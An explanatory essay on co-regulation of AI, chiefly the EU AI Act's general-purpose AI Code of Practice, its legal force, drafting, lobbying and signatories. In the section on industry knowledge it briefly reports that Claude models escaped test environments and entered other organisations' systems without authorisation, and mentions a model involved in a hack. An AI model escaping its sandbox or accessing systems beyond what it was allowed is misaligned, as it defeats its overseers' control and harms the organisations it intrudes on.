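# Co-regulation of AI: codes of practice between self-regulation and hard law

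## What is co-regulation, and why use it for AI?

Co-regulation is a way of governing an industry in which a law sets binding objectives, the industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting them, and the state keeps the power to enforce. It lies between self-regulation, where companies write and police their own rules with no legal duty behind them, and hard law, where an authority or a court enforces binding legal rules. Governments tried it on Australian supermarket checkouts and British financial services decades before anyone proposed it for artificial intelligence.

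The main example of co-regulation in AI is European. The EU's general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or the AI Act, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. The Act states each duty in a few lines, and a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign spells out how to meet them. The first code (the 2025 Code) appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had powers to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

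### Three tests

Politicians and companies use these labels loosely, so it helps to ask who writes each scheme's detailed rules, who enforces them, and what happens to a company that doesn't join.

| | Who writes the detail? | Who enforces it? | What happens to a company that stays out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies | The companies, or nobody | Nothing, in law |
| Co-regulation | Companies, often with others, within objectives fixed by law | A public authority, through the law behind the code | It must still meet the legal objectives, by its own route |
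| Hard law | A legislature or public authority | An authority or a court | It cannot stay out |

The EU set out its own version of the distinction in the European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003). There, self-regulation means that companies, unions or associations adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves". Co-regulation must start with a legislative act that sets the objectives, entrusts recognised parties in the field with reaching them, and provides for what happens if a party breaks the arrangement or the arrangement fails. In a report summarised in the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement*, a parliamentary committee urged Parliament to reject co-regulation laws that lacked explicit provisions for verification and for a "call-back mechanism".

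The 2003 agreement also barred both methods "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". Read literally, this would have ruled out a code under the AI Act, whose first article lists the protection of fundamental rights among its aims. A new agreement replaced the old one in 2016 and left out both the definitions and the ban, so no formal obstacle remains. But the worry behind the ban still applies, since a code can settle choices that belong to elected lawmakers by treating them as technical details.

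A current example of self-regulation is the White House's two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also reported as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Under the commitment, companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) should set up four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended; an internal team checks that the controls work; an independent outside auditor checks again; and a committee of the company's board receives all the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

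So the companies write the detail. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A developer that never signed faces no legal consequence. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a self-regulatory standard, but found other questions of frontier governance unanswered. Duball quoted Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who took the opposite view that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The agreement includes a statement that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

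### Enforced self-regulation and the shadow of hierarchy

The theory of a middle way between self-regulation and hard law owes much to the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) argued that the state could never afford enough inspectors. Companies could inspect themselves more often and with more understanding, but he thought it naive to rely on them to do so because, though they might be more capable than the government, they were "not necessarily more willing".

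His remedy was compulsory self-regulation, in which the government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, after giving citizens' groups a chance to comment. The company then pays for its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors audit how independent and tough that group is. If management overrules the head of compliance, the head of compliance must report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Breaking the approved rules is itself an offence.

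This already had a precedent in American mining, where operators wrote their own plans for holding up mine roofs and federal officials approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sent a mine official to prison for 60 days for departing from the approved plan. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) said they knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had ratified.

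The same book distinguishes enforced self-regulation, which produces rules for a single firm, from co-regulation, which produces a common text for a whole industry. It defines co-regulation as self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight or ratification. The 2025 Code combines elements of both. It is a common text, but each signatory with a model in the most capable class agrees to write its own safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

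Ayres and Braithwaite used a pyramid of sanctions and regulatory strategies to explain why companies would cooperate. At the base, the regulator persuades and lets industry run its own affairs. Higher up, it uses more intrusive rules and harsher penalties. The regulator climbs when an industry performs badly and comes down when the industry improves. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency that can climb higher will have to climb less often, because companies prefer the base to the top. Political scientists associate a related idea, the "shadow of hierarchy", with Fritz Scharpf. It holds that industry cooperates when the state can credibly impose something worse.

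When a technology is complex, the state asks for industry's help because it lacks the knowledge to write good rules alone, but this may also mean it doesn't look able to carry out its threat to regulate. Ayres and Braithwaite's partial solution is that even harsh, badly fitting rules can work as a penalty that drives firms to negotiate something better. But the government has to be willing to impose them and live with the damage, and companies have to believe that it is. The AI Act provides such a fallback by allowing the Commission to adopt binding common rules if no adequate code exists. The White House commitment has almost no threat behind it, since the president who convened the signatories opposes federal legislation and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

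### The argument for AI

Supporters of co-regulation for AI argue first that the technology changes faster than statutes. The AI Act is good evidence for this. When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, the text had no regime for general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers had to write new rules during their negotiations. A legislature can keep a statute from becoming outdated by wording it generally, but general wording is hard to enforce. Ayres and Braithwaite gave the example of company accounts, which the law often required only to be "true and fair". Prosecutors struggled because a defendant could always find an eminent accountant to approve its methods. Someone therefore has to add detail to the law and keep that detail up to date.

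The usual reply is that industry need not be the one to write the detailed rules. A regulator can write technical rules under powers from the legislature and update them without a new statute, and the AI Act gives the Commission powers of this sort. The pace of AI is therefore a reason to delegate rule-writing, but it doesn't by itself show that companies should take part.

Co-regulation assumes that the companies hold the knowledge. Older evidence for this from other industries is fairly strong. Braithwaite described an Australian drug plant that the government inspected for one day a year, sending one inspector and warning staff in advance. The parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. In American securities trading, the dealers' own association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected 5.5 percent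 of the dealers outside the association the following year. AI has a similar gap. Developers test models that outsiders have not seen, and much of the public evidence about failures comes from the developers' own disclosures. Mascellino recounted, for instance, that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

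Frontier AI also avoids one weakness of this regulatory model. Self-inspection suits large firms, but Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that direct government monitoring works better where companies are too small to afford a compliance group. A few rich companies develop the most capable AI models, so an agency would have only a handful of safety plans to read, whereas the American mine-safety agency had to deal with a whole industry of operators.

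However, companies may not be willing to regulate themselves well. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that knowledge to inspect itself well or to argue for rules that burden it little. Ogus (1997) reported in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the economic literature, that public choice theorists, with support from empirical studies, regard rent-seeking (using rules to win private advantage) as inherent in delegated self-regulation. Enough rent-seeking leads to regulatory capture, where regulation favours the interests of the companies it is meant to restrain. Knowledge inside a company may also never reach the people who make decisions. Duball relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before one of its models was involved in a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Braithwaite's duty to report when a compliance director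 is overruled, which has no equivalent in a voluntary pledge, addresses roughly this situation.

The standard protection against capture is to bring in outsiders. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to include public interest groups as a third party to watch both the regulator and the firms. They also expected national campaign groups to fight harder over a nationwide standard than over one factory's permit, which is a reason to prefer a common code to private bargains with each developer. Whether the outsiders have the time and expertise to participate effectively varies from one drafting process to the next.

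The last premise, that codes are quick to revise, is weaker than it looks. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that privately written rules adapt faster than statutes, but they were writing about rules for a single firm. They reasoned that one company can reach agreement sooner than an industry can, and that a regulator can let one firm try something new without setting a precedent for the rest. An industry-wide code loses much of that advantage because it has to satisfy competitors with different products, as well as anyone else involved in drafting it. Easy revision can also help a company that wants weaker rules, since a commitment can be removed from a code without a vote in parliament.

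### The EU's precedent: disinformation

According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, EU policymakers long regarded codes as a poor substitute for law and began to favor them only as digital technology started to move faster than legislation. The nearest precedent for the AI codes is the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which moved from self-regulation to co-regulation in about seven years.

Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the original version in October 2018. Their promises included cutting advertising income for those spreading disinformation, labelling political advertisements and acting against fake accounts. The Commission had pushed for the code, but no statute backed it. A panel of media, civil-society and academic representatives reviewed the draft, found that it had no measurable objectives or enforcement tools, and declined to call it self-regulation.

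Official evaluations supported much of this. In September 2020 the Commission found that the code had made platforms more open about their policies, but that companies applied it unevenly across services and countries and lacked shared definitions, and that the available data was inadequate for checking results. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had fallen short of holding platforms accountable. These findings concern process, because neither body could measure how much disinformation the code had prevented.

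The Commission issued guidance for a stronger code in May 2021, and 34 signatories presented one in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. This took 13 months, compared with 22 months from proposal to adoption for the Digital Services Act, the EU statute on online platforms. That is a smaller difference than supporters of the code might expect. The statute also changed the code's purpose, because very large platforms would now have a legal duty to assess and reduce risks such as harm to public debate, and following a code could count as one way of doing so.

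Twitter, soon renamed X, left the code in May 2023. Under the earlier 2018 code, leaving would have ended the company's obligations. This time Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that its legal obligations remained. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, partly over its measures against information manipulation. Whether a legal duty remains after a company leaves a code is the test in the last column of the table above.

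In February 2025, the Commission and the board of national digital regulators endorsed the Code of Practice on Disinformation as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July 2025. Independent auditors now check each year whether the very large platforms that signed are keeping their commitments. Legal backing makes such commitments more useful to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube and would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the conversion.

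### The AI Act's duties and the late arrival of codes

The AI Act imposed legal duties from the start. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

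Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act does not specify which evaluations or how much mitigation would be enough. A code of practice under Article 56 is meant to do so.

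Codes of practice entered the Act late. Neither the Council, where national governments sit, nor the Parliament had proposed them. The Council had wanted a later Commission act to extend the rules for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose systems, while the Parliament had wanted specific statutory duties for what it called foundation models. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", along with compulsory model cards (short documents describing a model).

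Codes appeared in the text during the closed final negotiations between the institutions. No public record shows who added them, but the timing and wording of the three governments' paper suggest that it probably influenced the addition. If so, the three governments got only part of what they asked for, because the statute left the detail to codes but kept the binding duties.

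## What legal force does a code have under the AI Act?

A code of practice gives providers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Those duties also bind providers that do not sign, so signing changes only how a provider proves that it complies and how closely the Commission is likely to question it.

### Article 56, step by step

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes written. The Office may invite national authorities and all providers of general-purpose models to take part in the drafting. Civil society groups, academics and other companies "may support the process". The Office and the AI Board, in which member states advise on the Act and coordinate its application, must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and sets clear objectives and measures for reaching them. The Office appointed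 outside experts to draft the 2025 Code.

The code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters offer all providers a way to show compliance with Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55, so it is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company joins the code by having a person with authority to bind it sign a form. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

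A code also needs an adequacy assessment, an official finding that it covers the duties it is meant to spell out. The Commission makes this assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish it. The 2025 Code was assessed under an earlier version of this procedure on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

The Commission and the Board must regularly monitor whether signatories are achieving the code's objectives. The AI Office has promised to review the 2025 Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated text. A company that signed the first version could therefore decline to sign a stricter update.

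Under Article 56(9), the Commission may impose common rules if no code was finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. It would do so through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. The 2025 Code was finalised three weeks before the deadline, so the Commission could now impose common rules only if the AI Office found the Code inadequate.

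### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, amended this procedure by making two changes to Article 56(6). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes against the old wording.

The larger change removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. Many copies of the Act online still include the deleted paragraph. The other change concerns the adequacy assessment, which the AI Office and the Board used to carry out jointly. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so in practice the Board has gone from joint assessor to adviser.

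The deletion ended a dispute over the word "approved". Under Article 55(2), a provider that doesn't follow an approved code or a harmonised standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. But the original Act didn't specify which procedure made a code approved. On one reading, only an implementing act could do so, because only the paragraph on implementing acts used the verb "approve". The Commission's guidance at one point took this view. If it had been correct, the code would have had no legal use for its first signatories, despite its adequacy assessment.

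A law professor who had co-chaired the drafting of the copyright chapter argued the opposite, that "approved" meant "assessed as adequate". He pointed to the EU's data protection law, under which a supervisory authority approves a code of conduct and the Commission may decide separately to give it general validity. In guidelines published in July 2025, eight days after the Code, the Commission also treated an adequacy assessment as enough.

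Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus (recitals are the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) adopts this second reading. According to the recital, providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The drafting is still untidy. Article 55(2) keeps the word "approved", though no approval procedure remains. The recital also refers to Article 54(2), on companies' representatives in the EU, evidently by mistake for Article 55(2).

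Lawmakers justified the deletion in the same recital by saying that codes "have limited legal effect" and don't need an implementing act. That is a good reason not to require formal approval of an ordinary code, but a weaker one for giving up general validity, which could have had a large effect. The Act never defined general validity, but the same professor took it to mean that the code would become the only way to comply, for signatories and non-signatories alike. The Commission can now replace a failed code with binding rules, but it cannot make a successful code binding on companies that refused to sign.

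Recital 41 also rules out a presumption of conformity for codes. Under this presumption, a company that follows a harmonised standard is taken to comply with the law it covers unless someone shows otherwise. Even before the amendment, Article 55(2) attached the presumption only to standards. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) both make the common mistake of describing the 2025 Code as giving companies this presumption. An authority acting against a company that follows a harmonised standard must first overcome the presumption, whereas following a code is only evidence in the company's favour, which the Commission weighs case by case and may find insufficient. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise states that the Code "cannot discharge a duty".

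### Codes and harmonised standards

The Act treats codes as a temporary measure. Providers of models with systemic risk may rely on one only "until a harmonised standard is published". Codes and standards are both voluntary, and providers may comply in another way, but the two have different authors and different legal force.

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | For the 2025 Code, experts appointed by the AI Office | Committees of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request |
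| How do they settle the text? | Rounds of comment, with no vote | Consensus, a public enquiry and normally a formal vote by national members |
| Who checks it? | The Commission, with the Board's opinion | The Commission, before citing it in the EU's Official Journal |
| What does following it give a company? | Evidence of compliance | A presumption of conformity |

According to the European Commission, a standard published by the standards bodies creates a presumption of conformity only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. Before that, Commission staff review the standard's substance against the Act.

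No harmonised standard yet exists for general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC have instead been working on standards for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or built into medical devices.

### Late standards and postponed law

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were to apply. To save time, the standards bodies then let drafts that pass their public enquiry skip the formal vote, an exceptional measure set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee deals with any comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a critic's objection may have no effect on the version companies use first.

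One standard, EN 18286, has been published. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the law (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

Other standards were much further behind in mid-2026. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and the logs that AI systems must keep (*prEN 18229-1*) went out for enquiry only in May. The cybersecurity and logging standards were projected for publication in January and May 2027.

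The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Recital 40 attributes the postponement to delayed standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The new dates still leave little time. The quality management standard took legal effect about three months after its adoption. At the same pace, a logging standard published at the end of May 2027 would take effect around the end of August, three months before companies must comply.

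The Act did not make the high-risk duties conditional on standards. Lawmakers could have let the duties apply on time, with companies complying by their own methods, as the Act allows, but they decided that the cost and confusion would be too great. Although no legislature had given the private committee power over the date, its timetable helped to delay parts of a binding statute by 12 to 16 months.

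Where standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, much as it can write common rules in place of a code. But Recital 40 lists these specifications among the things that were late. The shadow of hierarchy depends on the state having a replacement ready, and here it had none. The AI Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" to help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together, so part of lawmakers' response to their dependence on standards has been to seek more of them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the way standards are made has also become an official concern.

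The process went better for general-purpose models. The 2025 Code was published more than two months late, but still before the duties it explained took effect, and they took effect on schedule. Much of the difference is probably because the drafters didn't need consensus and could overrule objections. They also had less work, with only one code to write for a small group of companies.

Relying on outsiders can affect what a law means as well as its timing. Martino Lena (2026) argued in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has to enforce definitions it has little power over, because providers still partly decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and how much testing is enough.

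### From a statutory duty to an organisation chart

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but does not say who inside the company should do so. Commitment 8 of the 2025 Code addresses this. Under Measure 8.1, signatories define responsibilities for these risks "across all levels of the organisation" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). Measure 8.2 requires them to give the responsible people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires them to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

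Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks. The Code suggests a committee of the board.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves. This falls to executives who run the activities that create them, such as research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on them. It goes to an executive who does not run those activities, for instance a chief risk officer.
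- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate, which is a job for internal auditors or outside assessors.

Separating the executive who checks from the executives who build resembles the internal inspection group that Braithwaite proposed in 1982. In the safety framework it gives to the AI Office, each signatory describes how it allocates these responsibilities.

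Even this left companies unsure what to do. On 28 October 2026 the EU published the European Commission's study of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification was greatest there. It interprets the measure as a lawyer would a statute, by the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the idea that a rule should have practical effect). After a comparison with good practice in other safety-critical industries, it ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

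A commitment, a measure, a legal study and a checklist now elaborate on a few words of the statute, but only the statute is binding. A company could complete the whole checklist and still breach Article 55 if it managed its risks badly, or it could comply with a different management arrangement. The checklist will probably influence what companies do anyway because it is the most concrete guidance available, but it appeared almost 15 months after the duty began to apply.

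*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, found that the Code leaves providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Methods, baselines and formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare.

### Signing, signing in part and refusing

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately, as a signatory of the safety and security chapter only. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025. Withdrawals may explain the drop, but the list may also be incomplete, because the Commission names only companies that agree to be named and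 adds some late.

| | Full signatory, such as OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it show compliance on transparency and copyright? | By following the Code | By other adequate means | By other adequate means |
| How does it show compliance on systemic risk? | By following the Code | By following the Code | By other adequate means |
| What will the Commission mainly examine? | Whether it keeps to the Code | Whether it keeps to the safety chapter, and its own measures for the rest | Its own measures, and whether they satisfy the Act |

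Signing the Code has several advantages. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories that it would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. A company that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. If a signatory breaks the law, the Commission must take its commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, though the Act doesn't guarantee a reduction. The other benefits depend on how the Commission has said it will use its discretion, and it could change those plans.

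For large companies, these attractions mostly outweighed their objections. Google signed even though Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, complained that parts of the Code departed from EU copyright law or could expose trade secrets. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

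xAI made a narrower choice. In July 2025 it announced its support for AI safety and for that chapter, but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and the Code's other parts harmful to innovation. The Act doesn't provide for this combination. Article 56(7) lets a provider without systemic-risk models sign up to the Article 53 duties alone, which is the reverse of what xAI did. The Commission accepted the signature anyway, so in practice the 2025 Code works as three codes that a company can sign separately. xAI took on the longest chapter and must now defend its own approach to the two subjects that every other signatory handles through the Code.

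Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention board committees or chief risk officers. But the Code still affects Meta because, as GovAI noted, it also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative methods of companies that haven't signed. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, concluded from the requests sent in August 2026 that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way. The expectation Mätzler describes is stricter than the law, which requires compliance with the Act and not with the chapters.

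Meta keeps the right to argue that a particular measure isn't necessary to satisfy Article 55. Until July 2026, the Commission might have removed that right by giving the 2025 Code general validity. To do so now, it would have to find the Code inadequate and write its own common rules.

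## Who wrote the 2025 Code, and did industry capture it?

Thirteen outside experts wrote the 2025 Code. The companies it addresses commented on three drafts, met the drafters in separate workshops and decided at the end whether to sign. They had no vote on the text, so whether industry captured the Code depends on how much these other kinds of influence changed it.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, and opened a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They came from AI developers, companies that build on the developers' models, civil society and universities, and they could join four working groups. One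 group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it.

The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid chairs and vice-chairs to lead the groups and write the text. Most held posts outside the EU, at universities such as Stanford, Oxford and Montréal, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. Signatories of the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright work. Peukert, whose reading of the word "approved" prevailed in the AI Omnibus, has since defended much of the process he took part in.

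The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants sent 354 written responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs had only five weeks between the first two drafts, and they warned that a passage might be unchanged because they had not reached it yet. The third draft came about a month late. The final Code appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the official adequacy assessments followed on 1 August.

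The AI Office had considerable influence of its own. It chose the drafters, wrote the consultation questions and gave legal advice throughout. It also wrote the template for the public summary of training content in-house, although the Act lists that summary among the matters for a code. Every provider has to use the template, whether or not it signs the Code.

This differs from how industries usually write codes. The platforms and advertisers that signed the disinformation code wrote their own promises, and companies or their associations draft codes of conduct under EU data protection law. Standards committees include many companies and work by consensus. The chairs of the 2025 Code could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and according to Peukert they sometimes did. The process resembled an expert committee that consults widely, except that the companies could decline to sign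 the result.

### Access to the drafters

Providers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The AI Office announced the first in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). It said discussions would follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and promised to give high-level minutes to all the other participants.

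Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process in April 2025 using interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list for the workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* cites sources who said that the other participants never received the minutes. About 350 other organisations could attend only working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves during the meetings. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant from the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

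The main reply is that Article 56(3) gives providers a part in the drafting and everyone else only a supporting role. Peukert added that providers are the only companies that can sign the Code and know best how their technology works, and that the chairs were free to meet anyone who asked. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act didn't require the Office to include civil society at all. These points justify the workshops, but not keeping the minutes from everyone else or leaving the civil society workshop until the text was nearly settled.

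Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but nobody voted, so their greater numbers mattered little.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. Wavestone, the French firm that led the consortium, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working for the AI Office. Intellera, the second member, belonged to the consultancy Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third, the think tank CEPS, received membership fees from all the big technology companies. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported in June that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman.

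Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and communications, and also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The summaries could have introduced bias, because the chairs had hundreds of submissions to read in a few weeks. However, the campaign groups gave no example of a slanted summary, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

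Access seems to have become less equal towards the end. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) wrote in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, that experts in the working groups saw the Commission become much less open from around the third draft. The US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code that spring. In June 2025, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few US companies were pressing the Commission to put their interests above the views of 1,000 stakeholders.

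Signatories have kept a regular channel to the regulator since then. The AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the taskforce discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessments, and how companies should be open about web crawling and copyright, according to *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* by the civil society project CADE. A regulator needs to talk to the companies it supervises, but writers and publishers, who have as much at stake in the copyright questions as those companies, cannot join a body of signatories.

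### What changed between the drafts

Access matters only if it changed the text. The drafts are public, so anyone can follow a provision from one version to the next.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that signatories must assess | Optional | Covered only if a signatory's own analysis finds a systemic risk |
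| Performance indicators | Preliminary examples | None | None |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Due diligence | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |
| Risk assessment by outsiders | A separate commitment | Required before release | Kept, except for models similar to ones already found safe |
| Protection of whistleblowers | A separate commitment | A separate commitment | No separate commitment |

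The clearest sign of lobbying is in how the Code treats discrimination. The second draft divided risks into "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and a weaker class of "additional risks for consideration", which included other threats to fundamental rights. Google and Microsoft then asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the weaker class. Corporate Europe Observatory found identical wording in the two competitors' confidential papers. The third draft moved discrimination to the weaker class, so signatories would have to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

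Lawmakers who had helped shape the Act protested, as Fortune (2025) reported in March. The final Code abolished the two classes, a change Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed. But it still names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories first decide for themselves whether threats to fundamental rights amount to a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft therefore kept part of what they had won. Their position also has a respectable legal argument behind it, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems discriminate too.

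Performance indicators were meant to make the Code measurable, and the Act says that codes should include them "as appropriate". In the second draft, the chairs sketched how the indicators would work. If a company found that its model had a certain dangerous capability, it would put certain protections in place, and indicators would track whether the protections worked. The third draft dropped the indicators, and the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

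Providers gained from this change, because a company that reports on its own methods is harder to fault than one that misses a numerical target. The AI Office lost a way to measure their compliance, and the first disinformation code had shown that official evaluators can do little with a code that has no measurable objectives. But the evidence that lobbying caused the change is weak. The chairs had called the indicators preliminary and complained that they had too little time to write them, and good numerical tests for AI risks were hard to find.

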